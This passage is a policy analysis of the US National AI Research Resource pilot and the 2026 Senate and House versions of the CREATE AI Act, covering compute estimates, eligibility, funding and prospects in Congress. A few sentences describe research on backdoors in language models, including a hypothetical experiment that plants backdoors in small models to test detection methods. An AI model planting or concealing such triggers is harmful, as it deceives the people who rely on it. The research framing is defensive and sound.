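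Other projects study how models can go wrong. A University of Washington team studied backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in its input. The project's title gives the main finding, that effective backdoor mitigation "depends on the pre-training objective", the task a model learns in its first and longest stage of training, so a defense that works on one model may fail on one trained with a different objective. University of Utah researchers examined whether language models stay accurate and robust after compression, which makes them smaller and cheaper to run.

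Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared tool, may prove the most useful to safety researchers. It uses the pilot's resources and a supercomputer at the University of Illinois to let scientists look inside large language models while they run. Antypas says the aim is to let researchers probe and alter the internals of trillion-parameter models. Very few university groups could run a model that large on their own machines.

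### How far 10,000 GPU-hours go

Two rules of thumb help estimate how large a model an allocation can train. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. To make good use of the computing, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters therefore takes about 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations to train.

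A researcher with 10,000 GPU-hours on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a good working rate for an H100, can run 10,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 1.4 × 10²², operations. Dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives a model of about 11 billion parameters, trained on about 220 billion tokens. Because of the square root, a model twice as large takes four times as much computing.

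One of the first 35 projects got five times as many hours. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, reports that a team led by Chinmay Hegde received 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta, a University of Illinois machine with older chips. Delta's A100s run at about half the speed of an H100, according to one of Michael and Middelkoop's samples. If all the hours were on A100s, the allocation was worth around 25,000 H100-hours, enough to train a model of about 17 billion parameters from scratch.

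Leading companies use far more computing power than the pilot provides. CSET estimated how many days the pilot's original machines, all running at full speed, would take to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the best models of early 2024. Its figures imply that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra. Companies seldom publish such numbers now. If training computation has kept growing 3.3 times a year, the rate Stanford HAI estimated, since Gemini Ultra came out in December 2023, a leading model in late 2026 takes about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations. This extrapolation could easily be several times too high or too low.

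| | Operations | Equivalent H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 1.4 × 10²² | 10,000 |
| The NYU allocation | 3.6 × 10²² | 25,000 |
| All of the pilot's early allocations together (CSET, 2024) | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 million |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 14 million |
| A leading model in late 2026 (extrapolated) | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.25 billion |

By this estimate, training the leading model takes 50,000 times as much computing as the NYU team received. The five university machines with H100-class chips would need about a century to train it. Even if the extrapolation were far off, an academic still could not train such a model.

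The largest academic awards are growing, too. Granted reports that one deep partnership gives selected teams thousands of GB200s, a newer NVIDIA chip, at the national computing facility that the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) leads. A team with 2,000 chips for a month would have 1.44 million GPU-hours. TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) projects that the facility's main machine, Horizon, will run AI applications up to 100 times as fast as its predecessor, or more. This would help academics a great deal, but such an award would still be less than 1% of the computing for a leading model.

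### What safety researchers can do with it

Most safety research does not require training a leading model. The NYU team planned to edit the parameters of existing models that handle both images and text, so that the models would follow safety rules without full retraining. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes about 30 GPU-hours by the six-operations rule. Real runs are less efficient, but even if each took ten times as many GPU-hours, a researcher with 10,000 GPU-hours could do more than 30 runs, with different data or safety methods each time.

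Small models also make controlled experiments possible. A model with a billion parameters takes about 83 GPU-hours to train under the same assumptions, so 10,000 GPU-hours is enough to train 120 of them. A team could plant a backdoor in half of them and test whether a detection method can tell which ones have it. Companies could do this too, but they have less reason to publish the result when a method fails.

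Testing finished models is even cheaper. At the prices in Michael and Middelkoop's sample, OpenAI's pledge of $1 million in credits would buy 67 billion tokens of output, or 67 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. The quality of the tests and what the company permits limit this kind of work more often than cost does.

Even with a large allocation, academics lack the weights and training data of private models. They also cannot rerun a leading model's training with one thing changed, which would be the most direct way to find out where a dangerous behavior came from. They have to study smaller or openly released models instead. The findings will sometimes carry over, but a behavior that appears only in the largest models will not show up in a model with 11 billion parameters.

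### Did the pilot make the difference?

The count of 800 projects shows that many researchers used the pilot, but not what they would have done without it. In *NAIRR at 2 years*, NSF wrote that for many teams the research "would otherwise have been difficult or impossible". By September 2026 NSF had softened this to "may have been", which fits the evidence better.

That evidence is mostly users' own accounts. Stanford HAI quotes a robotics researcher saying that a project using models of at least 7 billion parameters "would not be possible" without the GPU-hours. Hongbo Zhang of Middle Tennessee State University told Government Technology that a project on farm robots needed more computing than the campus had. Feng Liu of Stevens Institute of Technology, who studies epilepsy, described a smaller benefit. Liu's group already had a few GPUs, but the pilot cut training time from a few weeks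 to a few days, which helped the group finish a paper. All three accounts are believable, but grateful users have reason to overstate the benefit, and none of them could know for sure what other computing they would have found without the pilot.

Researchers could also seek AI resources outside the pilot. NSF's older ACCESS program allocates some of the same supercomputers, and researchers can apply to it without an existing grant. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten programs that offer academics AI resources, including the NAIRR pilot and six offered directly by OpenAI or Anthropic. Without the pilot, some NAIRR projects would surely have obtained resources through one of these other programs.

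The pilot may also have taken computing time from other scientists. CSET noted that many of the pilot's original machines were already near capacity with non-AI research. When NSF gives an AI project 50,000 hours on a full machine, other researchers wait longer or get less time. Donated cloud computing and newly built machines add to the total supply, but the net gain is smaller than the sum of the allocations.

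NSF planned to evaluate the pilot in fiscal year 2026 if it had the resources. According to the evaluation plan, it would study either the lessons learned or the early outcomes, in one subject area such as trustworthy AI or human health. NSF was considering interviews, document review and descriptive analysis as methods. The plan does not mention a comparison group. Without one, NSF could describe what the projects achieved but not how much of it was due to the pilot. No results appear to be public.

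NSF has undergone a more rigorous evaluation before. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the National Science Foundation* (2023) compared the publications, patents and private investment of small businesses that had won NSF grants with those of similar businesses that had not. The same approach would suit NAIRR because the pilot has turned down many applicants. NSF could compare teams whose proposals narrowly succeeded with those whose proposals narrowly failed, checking two years later which had finished the research they proposed.

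## What the Senate and House texts of 2026 would do

Congress has two current versions of the CREATE AI Act, and they differ even on whether NSF would have to create NAIRR. The Senate version is S. 4441, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), which Young introduced on April 29. The House version is the substitute that replaced the text of H.R. 2385 at the June markup.

After a committee reports a bill, the House normally prints a new copy with the amendments merged in, but in early September LegiScan's *US HB2385* still listed the March 2025 text as the latest. The closest thing to a reported text of the House bill is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), a draft dated June 22, plus the one change the committee made to it. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed that change, which is in the House Science Committee's *Amendment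 to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). Her page and line numbers match the June 22 draft exactly, so this is very probably the text the committee adopted.

### What the two texts share

Both texts would add a new title to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the law that set up the task force, and use that law's definition of NAIRR. The US Code defines it as a system that gives researchers and students in all scientific fields access to computing, housed together with public datasets that are ready for AI use. Housing them together avoids moving very large datasets over the internet, which can take days.

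Under either text, NSF would use NAIRR to advance AI research and other research that uses AI, and to develop the workforce's AI skills. NAIRR would connect researchers and educators to resources from federal agencies, state governments and nongovernment organizations. Those resources would have to include computing, data, software, models, testbeds and educational materials.

Neither text requires NSF to buy any computers or sets a minimum amount of computing. NSF could comply by offering a hundredth of the 192 to 240 million GPU-hours the task force wanted at the opening. The pilot already connects researchers to most of the resources on the list. Both texts would therefore do more to give the existing program a legal basis than to build the larger one the task force planned.

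These are the main differences:

| | Senate text | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to create NAIRR | Within one year | Only if NSF's director finds the pilot successful; no deadline |
| Management | Program office inside NSF, which may delegate tasks | NSF's director, who may choose an operating entity |
| Annual public report | NSF's director | Operating entity |
| Rule on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Bars people who work for or represent those governments | Bars organizations that operate in those countries |
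| Use by congressional staff | Yes, for their official work | Only for education about AI |
| Open source | NAIRR's own software and users' software | NAIRR's own resources and contributed ones |
| Staff citizenship | No rule | Citizens, nationals and permanent residents only |
| Funding from other agencies | No express permission | Express permission |
| Authorized sum | None | None |

### Whether NSF would have to act

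The Senate text requires NSF's director to establish NAIRR within one year of the bill becoming law. Under the House substitute, the director must establish it only after determining that the pilot "is successful". The substitute sets no criteria for success and no deadline for the decision. The director would not have to publish reasons or report to Congress, and would break no explicit rule by never deciding.

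The condition may not matter much at first. NSF has publicly praised the pilot and already chosen an organization to run NAIRR, so it would be hard for it to call the pilot a failure now. NSF doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of the pilot, but the director would not need much evidence.

The risk is greater if the director delays the decision. Under the House text, a director under pressure to cut costs could put it off indefinitely, while under the Senate text, doing so would mean missing a legal deadline. Agencies do miss such deadlines, and there is no automatic penalty, but members of Congress could press the director about the delay at hearings. The House bill would therefore "permanently establish" NAIRR, as the advocates quoted earlier say, only once the director had made the finding.

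### Who would run it

The Senate text would create a Program Management Office inside NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which already pays for research computing. The program office would draw up NAIRR's budget, coordinate contributions and write the rules on access and security. It could also delegate operational tasks "as needed" to one or more nongovernment organizations, after an open competition. NSF could run everything itself or, for example, assign user training to one organization and the website to another.

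Under the House substitute, NSF's director would oversee NAIRR without a program office and "may" choose one operating entity by competition. That entity would then do most of the detailed work, including running the website, writing policies, hiring specialists, training new users and modernizing the equipment.

The operating entity would also publish the annual report on NAIRR's performance, so it would be reviewing its own work. If NSF didn't choose an operating entity, it's unclear whether anyone would have to write the report. The Senate text requires NSF's director to publish an annual progress report whether or not there is an operating entity. That would also be a self-assessment, but Congress can question an agency head more easily than it can a contractor.

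The Senate text adds an advisory committee to assess the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, including its management of NAIRR, and exempts the committee from the federal law that generally requires advisory committees to meet in public. The House substitute has no advisory committee but requires NSF to coordinate with an existing committee of federal agencies when it establishes NAIRR.

### Who could use it

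Under both texts, the typical user would be a US-based researcher, educator or student affiliated with an eligible organization. Eligible organizations include universities, nonprofits, federal agencies, federally funded research centers and small businesses that have received federal funding. NSF would have to write detailed rules based on this wording, so the cases below are interpretations of the text, and NSF might decide some of them differently.

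Under both texts, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan would be eligible regardless of citizenship, because the student is based in the United States. This includes a Chinese or Indian citizen on a student visa, but not an American doing a doctorate in Toronto. Neither text defines "based", so it is less clear whether a Michigan student who spends a year in a German laboratory would qualify.

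The Senate text excludes anyone who works for, or has authority to act for, the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The list of countries comes from a section of the US Code on the military's purchases of magnets and metals. The exclusion would not affect most Chinese students in the United States. It is less clear whether it would cover a visiting professor on leave from a state university in Beijing, because the text leaves open whether an employee of a public university works for the government.

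A startup that has won a federal grant would qualify under both texts. Neither sets a minimum grant size or a time limit, so a single small grant from ten years ago appears to be enough. Both also waive a rule that lets the government count related companies together when deciding whether a business is small. This helps a startup whose main investor controls several other companies.

The same startup with only private money would not qualify automatically, but the directors of NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) could jointly admit it. The Senate text lets them approve a single organization, while the House text lets them approve only a category, such as all US startups with fewer than 20 employees. The Senate's version is more flexible, but it would give individual companies a reason to lobby for an exception.

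A founder might also gain access through a university. A professor who also runs a privately funded startup is affiliated with an eligible institution, and neither text limits that professor to using the resource for university work. NSF would probably address this in its application rules. The pilot already requires projects to publish their results, which makes it less attractive for commercial work.

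The Senate text's list of eligible organizations includes Congress, agencies of the judicial branch, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Their staff could use NAIRR after showing that the job requires it. For example, a congressional aide preparing for a hearing could use it to test how often chatbots give wrong answers about voting.

In the House text, only federal executive-branch agencies and federally funded research centers have this route. The operating entity would make resources available to Congress, but for educating officials and employees about AI. The aide could probably use NAIRR to learn how chatbot testing works, but running the tests for the hearing would be harder to justify. GAO's auditors would have the same problem.

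A research scientist at a large technology company would normally be ineligible under both texts. Joining a consortium would not help, because every member must itself belong to an eligible group. The company could still contribute computing or models. The scientist might qualify through a part-time university post, since neither text defines how close an affiliation must be.

### A US university with a campus in China

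Under the House substitute, an eligible organization "may not operate within a foreign country of concern". The US Code defines these countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any others that the Secretary of State adds. Users' eligibility is subject to this rule, so the plainest reading is that everyone at a university that operates in China would lose access.

New York University, for example, has a degree-granting campus in Shanghai. The NYU engineering team that received 50,000 GPU-hours in the pilot's first round works in New York, but it could be excluded because the House rule applies to the organization. Under the Senate text, the team's members would be eligible unless they worked for or represented one of the four governments. Researchers based in Shanghai would be ineligible under either text.

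NSF could read the House rule more narrowly. The substitute doesn't define "operate", and American universities generally run campuses in China jointly with a Chinese university, through a separate legal entity. NSF might therefore decide that the American university itself does not operate there. It might also decide that the rule only bars using NAIRR from inside the listed countries.

The committee is unlikely to have intended the broadest reading, in which the rule covers every kind of operation. Federal agencies are eligible organizations too, and the State Department runs an embassy in Beijing, so that reading would bar State Department employees from using NAIRR. But a university with a campus in China could not count on NSF accepting this argument, and it would have a lot to lose if NSF rejected it.

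The House rule also allows some people whom the Senate rule would exclude. Someone paid by the Chinese government who also has a post at a small Ohio college would be eligible under the House rule if the college does not operate in China, though other research-security laws might still exclude that person. A joint campus can create security risks of its own, for instance if staff share accounts, but NSF could address those with access controls. The Senate rule is better targeted because it depends on who the user works for.

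The House bill of March 2025 had a rule much like the Senate's but cited the wrong paragraph. Congress had moved the list of countries to a different subsection three months earlier, so the bill instead cited a paragraph about which military officials may approve exceptions. The Senate text cites the list correctly.

### Fees and the free tier

Both texts let NSF charge for access and keep the money, but they also require a free tier, without setting its size. If Congress provided $30 million, the amount Heinrich included in a spending bill for fiscal year 2025, and NSF spent it all on computing at the illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the free tier would come to 15 million GPU-hours, enough for 1,500 projects of 10,000 GPU-hours each.

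The House text ties the free tier to "appropriated funds", while the Senate text uses the broader term "available funds", which could include fees from paying users. The Senate text also expressly overrides the law that normally requires agencies to send their receipts to the Treasury, and lets NSF spend the fees without a further appropriation. The House text is less explicit on both points.

The House text allows cost-based charges for resources beyond a free or subsidized tier. The Senate text allows them for "specified" users, so NSF could more easily charge a small business from its first hour of use while professors paid nothing. If NSF kept the fees, it would have a reason to favor users who can pay. To prevent this, both texts require a fee schedule that keeps research as NAIRR's primary purpose.

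### Open source and interoperability

The Senate text would have NSF encourage the open-source release of the software that runs NAIRR and any software that researchers develop with its resources. If a team used NAIRR to build a tool for detecting backdoors in AI models, for example, NSF would encourage the team to publish the code.

A clause in the House substitute originally covered only resources for administering NAIRR. Foushee's amendment extended it to contributed resources and added that they should be "interoperable across platforms", meaning they should work with different providers' systems. Without interoperability, a researcher who moves from one company's cloud to a university machine may have to rewrite much of their code.

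The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* says the amendment "ensures" that NAIRR resources are interoperable, but the text only has NSF write guidelines to encourage this "to the extent practicable". A company could still contribute by letting researchers send questions to a private model while keeping the weights secret. The House clause also no longer covers what users build, so it would not encourage the backdoor team to publish.

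### Research security and staff

The Senate text bases its research security rules on a presidential memorandum of January 2021 and any policy that replaces it. Future presidents could therefore change NAIRR's security rules without new legislation. The program office and any outside organization that took on part of its work would each have to name a person responsible for following the rules.

The House text relies on laws, which only Congress can change. One of them deals with foreign recruitment programs that, for example, pay researchers to hand over unpublished data or require them to hide their ties. The US Code also forbids federal research agencies from discriminating by race, ethnicity or national origin when they apply these security rules. That protection would matter in a program with many foreign-born users.

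Only the House text restricts who may work for NAIRR. It would require NSF to ensure that staff are US citizens, nationals or lawful permanent residents. This seems to mean the operating entity's employees, although the text refers to staff hired under "this subsection" and the hiring provision is in the previous one.

On that reading, the operating entity could not employ an engineer on a temporary work visa. The same engineer could still work at a university supercomputer center that supplies NAIRR with computing, and could use NAIRR as a researcher. The rule would add some protection around the people with the widest access to the system, but it would shrink the pool of specialists the entity could hire.

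### Help from other agencies

The House text gives other parts of government a larger role. It authorizes each agency on the existing interagency AI committee to provide resources to NAIRR or pay for them. The Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to support NAIRR "as practicable and appropriate", and the federally funded AI research institutes would have to coordinate with it.

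An agency can spend money only for purposes that Congress has allowed, so express permission could settle doubts about whether it may fund computing for NAIRR users. The House text gives other agencies that permission but lets them decline to contribute. The Senate text has the program office coordinate other agencies' contributions and accept resources in kind, but it does not expressly authorize those agencies to spend money on NAIRR. Neither text adopts the task force's plan to give such agencies most of NAIRR's money directly.

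The House text also requires NSF to seek partnerships with universities, companies and nonprofits that could contribute resources. NSF would have to publish the categories of contributors, but not their names or how much each gave. The Senate text requires only a summary of the types of resources available. Neither text limits how much of NAIRR the large cloud companies can supply, the issue critics raised in 2021.

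### What the House committee removed

The House Science Committee's substitute cut the bill from 27 pages to 13 and removed most of the outside checks on NAIRR. The committee described the substitute as "conforming and technical changes", which fits some of the changes. For example, the March 2025 bill (available in full on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex) defined NAIRR by citing a subsection that does not exist, and the substitute fixes this.

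The largest of these was a steering subcommittee, chaired by the head of OSTP and made up of senior officials from several agencies. It would have approved NAIRR's operating plan, reviewed its budget and helped choose the operating entity. It would also have defined performance indicators, measured NAIRR against them at least once a year, published the results and overseen a separate, periodic independent assessment.

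The March 2025 bill also required a program office at NSF with at least three full-time employees, compared with eight to ten in the task force's plan. That office would have assessed the operating entity every year and replaced it if its work was unsatisfactory. The substitute has NSF oversee the entity's contract but does not require an annual assessment.

There is a case for a simpler structure. The task force itself had dropped a second governing board, and a program with no guaranteed budget may not need a large hierarchy. A print of the previous Senate bill shows that the Commerce Committee had already struck out the steering subcommittee.

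Those reasons don't apply to the independent assessment. It would have added no layer of management, and the task force put the cost of outside evaluation at $5 million a year, about 1% of its proposed budget. It would also have addressed one of the pilot's main weaknesses, the lack of good evidence on how much of the research depended on the pilot. The Senate text does not require an independent assessment either.

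### Less emphasis on testing AI systems

The March 2025 bill gave NAIRR four purposes, one of which was to support "testing, benchmarking, and evaluation" of AI systems developed and deployed in the United States. Neither 2026 text includes this purpose. Researchers could still use NAIRR to test AI systems, because testing is a form of AI research and both texts list testbeds among the resources. But NSF would have no specific duty to support such testing.

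The March 2025 bill also reserved a "significant percentage" of each year's computing for projects mainly about privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation or trustworthiness. When requests exceeded supply, as they have throughout the pilot, reviewers would have given these projects priority consideration. The bill did not define "significant", so NSF would have had some freedom to set the percentage.

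Suppose two good proposals compete for the last 50,000 GPU-hours, one on detecting backdoors in language models and one on predicting crop yields. Under the March 2025 bill, the backdoor project would have had priority. Under either 2026 text, NSF could choose whichever it preferred. It could still favor safety research, as it did in the pilot's first call, or drop that preference, as it has largely done since.

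Of the cuts, this one probably matters most for AI safety. Supporters of the Senate bill have cited independent testing of companies' models as a reason to pass it, but the text doesn't list such testing as an aim. Neither text requires companies to give researchers access to their models.

The committee also removed minimum cybersecurity requirements, a process for auditing NAIRR's resources and the research done with them, and a way for staff, users and the public to report violations of scientific integrity anonymously. The substitute keeps a review of resources, such as datasets and models, for ethical, privacy and safety problems, but the section it cites for the details of that review no longer contains them.

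The House substitute broadens two safeguards in the March 2025 bill by adding civil rights and civil liberties to the review of resources and the training for new users. The Senate text has no comparable review and does not mention privacy, ethics or civil rights. Federal privacy law would still apply, but NSF would have to decide what further protections NAIRR needed.

The March 2025 bill also listed what NAIRR must offer when funds allowed, including commercial cloud services, a shared library of data and code, and a catalog of places to test AI systems. The shorter lists in the 2026 texts give NSF more freedom to adapt as technology changes. They no longer require commercial cloud services, so NSF could build NAIRR mainly on public machines if it had enough of them.

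### Donations and the missing sum

The last section of the March 2025 bill's new title, section 5605, was headed "NAIRR funding" but provided no public money. It authorized NAIRR to accept, to the maximum extent practicable, "donations of cash, services, and personal property from the private sector". Personal property here means movable goods, such as servers. According to the Computing Research Association, the sponsors argued that contributions would let NAIRR have an impact "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure".

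Section 5605 set no limit on donations and had no rules on conflicts of interest. A company could have given cash to a program whose users test that company's products. The bill would not have let donors choose the projects, but it didn't expressly stop them from attaching conditions.

Both 2026 texts omit section 5605 and mention only in-kind contributions, such as computing time or access to models. This probably matters less than it seems to, because NSF's founding law already allows the agency to accept donated money. But the change removes the suggestion that private donations should be NAIRR's main source of funding.

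Neither the Senate nor the House text specifies an amount of public funding, even as a ceiling, whereas the task force's draft bill would have authorized $440 million a year. Leaving out a figure avoids a fight over cost but leaves supporters without an official target to cite when they request funding.

The Computing Research Association, which speaks for computing researchers, warned of this problem in April 2025. It said that if Congress did not fund NAIRR, NSF would have to take the money from other parts of its budget, and that private donations were unlikely to make up the difference. It also questioned whether running NAIRR would be prudent without federal support. The association's reasoning is sound, though its members depend heavily on NSF grants and would be directly affected by such a shift.

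The warning applies most clearly to the Senate text, which would give NSF a year to establish NAIRR whether or not Congress provided any money. The text sets no minimum size, so NSF could comply cheaply by continuing something close to the pilot. Under the House text, the director could avoid the cost by not declaring the pilot a success. If the director did declare it a success, NSF would face the same choice between running a small NAIRR and taking money from its other research programs.

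## The 29–0 committee vote and the routes left to passage

### Ten bills in one meeting

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act along with nine other AI bills. Most of them would have NSF or NIST fund training, support research or write voluntary guidance, and none would regulate AI companies. The House Science Committee recorded these votes:

| Bill | Main purpose | Vote |
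|---|---|---|
| H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act | Establish NAIRR | 29–0 |
| H.R. 9341, AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Help agencies prepare data for training AI models | 29–0 |
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | Write NIST's AI center into law | 29–0 |
| H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Set up voluntary reporting of flaws in AI systems | 29–0 |
| H.R. 5351, NSF AI Education Act | Fund scholarships and training | 33–0 |
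| H.R. 6461, READ AI Models Act | Develop templates for documenting AI models | 35–0 |
| H.R. 8893, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Support standards for detecting AI-generated content | 35–0 |
| H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act | Fund fellowships in trustworthy AI | 35–0 |
| H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act | Support AI literacy in schools | 34–1 |
| H.R. 9372, Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Improve measurement of data centers' energy and water use | 34–1 |

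The committee vote on the CREATE AI Act was 29–0. Since 35 members voted on some of the other bills, at least six missed this vote.

Obernolte told the committee that as the computing needed for AI grows, "advanced AI research might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He wanted such research to continue at universities too.

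The meeting went smoothly partly because members avoided the harder disputes. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists nine withdrawn amendments. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull the data center bill if she even offered an amendment on how data centers affect nearby communities. Two amendments to the NSF education bill failed in recorded votes, including one for up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools.

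The longest discussion of money concerned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests AI models. Roll Call reports that H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2032, an amount that Obernolte called "insufficient" and Babin also wanted to raise. They postponed the decision to avoid endangering the bill. The CREATE AI Act specifies no dollar amount, which probably made a unanimous vote easier to get.

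### How broad the support is

By early September the House bill had 35 sponsors, or 8% of the chamber. Nine are Republicans, from six states, and LegiScan labels the measure a "Slight Partisan Bill" because most of the sponsors are Democrats. The bill has 34 cosponsors besides the lead sponsor, half as many as the 2023 version's 68, but a higher share of them are Republicans (24% compared with 18%).

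The committee vote is better evidence of Republican support than the sponsor list. Republicans hold the majority on the committee, and none of them voted no. Babin isn't a sponsor, but in a House Science Committee statement after the meeting, he praised the ten bills as a "bipartisan package" and said he looked forward to advancing them.

In the Senate, Young's first cosponsors were Heinrich, Rounds and Booker. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, announced his support on May 13, and by mid-June AIP counted five cosponsors. Counting Young, only six of the 100 senators have signed on, three from each party.

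In *Husted joins bill to advance AI for Americans* (Office of Sen. Jon Husted, 2026), the senators give different reasons for supporting the bill. Young and Husted stress competition with other countries. Rounds presents NAIRR as a way to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan and help universities in South Dakota. Heinrich wants safeguards against AI's harms, while Booker, like Obernolte, does not want a few large companies to shape AI research alone. A program that distributes computing power can serve all of these aims, but they could conflict when someone has to decide which projects come first.

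The endorsements are similarly varied. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists endorsements from IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers; SeedAI, a nonprofit that promotes wider access to AI; and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include large cloud companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors stronger AI safeguards, also endorsed the bill. MacKenzie reported that ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the bill would put research tools "into the hands of students, researchers, and entrepreneurs".

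Groups that often disagree about AI policy agree on this bill. But endorsing it requires little of them, since it would impose no duties on companies and authorize no specific sum. The wide support doesn't show that any group would give up another priority to get the bill passed.

### Where the bill stood in December

In July 2026 the House bill had cleared committee, but the Senate bill had only been introduced. The earlier version had gotten further by September 2024, when Axios reported that committees in both chambers had approved it.

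In early September, LegiScan still listed the June 25 vote as the latest action on H.R. 2385. It described the bill as "ordered to be reported", meaning the committee had voted to send it to the House but had not yet filed the written report that normally puts a bill on the House calendar. The missing report need not delay the bill, because the House can take it up under suspension of the rules before the committee files the report.

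Congress paid much more attention to AI that month, but mainly to rules for AI companies. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, but the House left anyway. Saxena's count of eleven AI bills out of committee and none on the House floor is from the same week.

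Neither chamber appears to have voted on the CREATE AI Act by December 6, 2026. That left four weeks before the bill would lapse.

### A fast-track House vote, then the Senate

The simplest route would start with Babin moving to suspend the rules and pass H.R. 2385. Because the committee vote was unanimous, the bill would probably get the two-thirds majority it needs, perhaps without a recorded vote. This step could take less than an hour.

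But House leaders have to choose to schedule it, and they haven't explained why they didn't do so before the recess. Lack of floor time explains only part of the delay, since the House passed a bill on data centers and energy costs on September 16, according to an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast. That bill would have state regulators consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need, which matters more urgently to many voters than researchers' access to GPUs.

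The Senate is the harder step. H.R. 3679, which would have NIST write AI resources for small businesses, passed the House easily and then stalled. The latest action in CongressDocket's timeline is its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026. An earlier bill with the same purpose was among the nine that the House Science Committee approved in September 2024 alongside the first CREATE AI Act, and like that act, it lapsed.

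H.R. 2385 would have only weeks to get through the Senate, where H.R. 3679 had most of a year. To save time, senators could agree unanimously to take the bill away from the Commerce Committee and pass it without debate. But they would have to accept the House text, including its condition that NSF first find the pilot successful, because replacing it with the text of S. 4441 would require another House vote.

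*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The CREATE AI Act should be easier to pass because it would place no new requirements on AI companies and has three Republican sponsors in the Senate. But a single senator who dislikes the bill's cost, or who wants something in return for consent, could still block fast-track passage.

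A House vote in December is therefore plausible, but both chambers are unlikely to pass the CREATE AI Act as a separate bill. A House vote alone would have little practical effect, because the bill would still lapse on January 3.

### The annual defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Because lawmakers expect it to become law, they often try to attach unrelated bills that would be hard to bring to the floor on their own. The 2020 law that the CREATE AI Act would amend passed this way.

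By mid-October, the House had passed its defense bill for fiscal year 2027, H.R. 8800, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). None of the CREATE AI Act's sponsors appears to have announced that either version included NAIRR, which they would have had good reason to publicize, so it is probably in neither.

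Members can propose many kinds of amendments to the defense bill on the House floor. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* includes proposals on neutron detectors and on whether the military may indefinitely detain American citizens. That stage is over for the House bill, so supporters would now have to get NAIRR into the final text, which leaders of the two armed services committees negotiate.

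Those negotiators can add bills that were in neither version if party leaders agree. They usually consult the committees that handle the subject, here House Science and Senate Commerce. House Science would be easy to persuade after its 29–0 vote. Senate Commerce has not voted on S. 4441, so its leaders would have to agree to a text their members had never debated or amended.

If they did agree, the defense bill's negotiators could settle the differences between the House and Senate texts themselves, and each chamber would vote on NAIRR as part of a bill that most members want to pass. The lack of an authorized sum for NAIRR would also help, because nobody would need to find offsetting savings elsewhere.

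The main difficulty is that supporters of stricter AI chip export controls also want their proposal in the defense bill, and it has a more obvious connection to national security. NAIRR is less contentious, which makes it easier to add, but few members would vote against the defense bill because it was left out. NAIRR's supporters would need a senior negotiator or party leader to insist on including it.

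### A year-end package

Party leaders sometimes combine many smaller bills with a spending bill that must pass before a deadline. The Science Committee's ten bills would suit such a package, since few members oppose any of them. The leaders of both chambers would still have to agree on the text, and there is no public sign that they plan to include NAIRR.

Congress already has one package containing NAIRR. LegiScan lists H.R. 8516 as related to the CREATE AI Act but doesn't explain the connection. The U.S. Congress's official text shows that NAIRR is section 201 of H.R. 8516, at the start of a title on research infrastructure. The rest of the bill covers more than research computing. A copy posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who also sponsors the CREATE AI Act, includes these measures:

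- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation
- US participation in organizations that write technical standards for AI
- A pilot program to support standards meetings in the United States
- NIST research on best practices for developing AI

H.R. 8516 went to seven House committees in April 2026, including Agriculture, Judiciary, and Ways and Means, while H.R. 2385 went only to Science. Each of the seven can ask for changes to its part of the bill or delay acting on it, so H.R. 8516 is a poor way to authorize the NAIRR quickly. It could be more useful to leaders as a draft if they decide to build a larger AI package.

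### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte has also put NAIRR in a far more contentious proposal. On June 4, three weeks before the committee meeting, he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Two more House members from each party joined the release.

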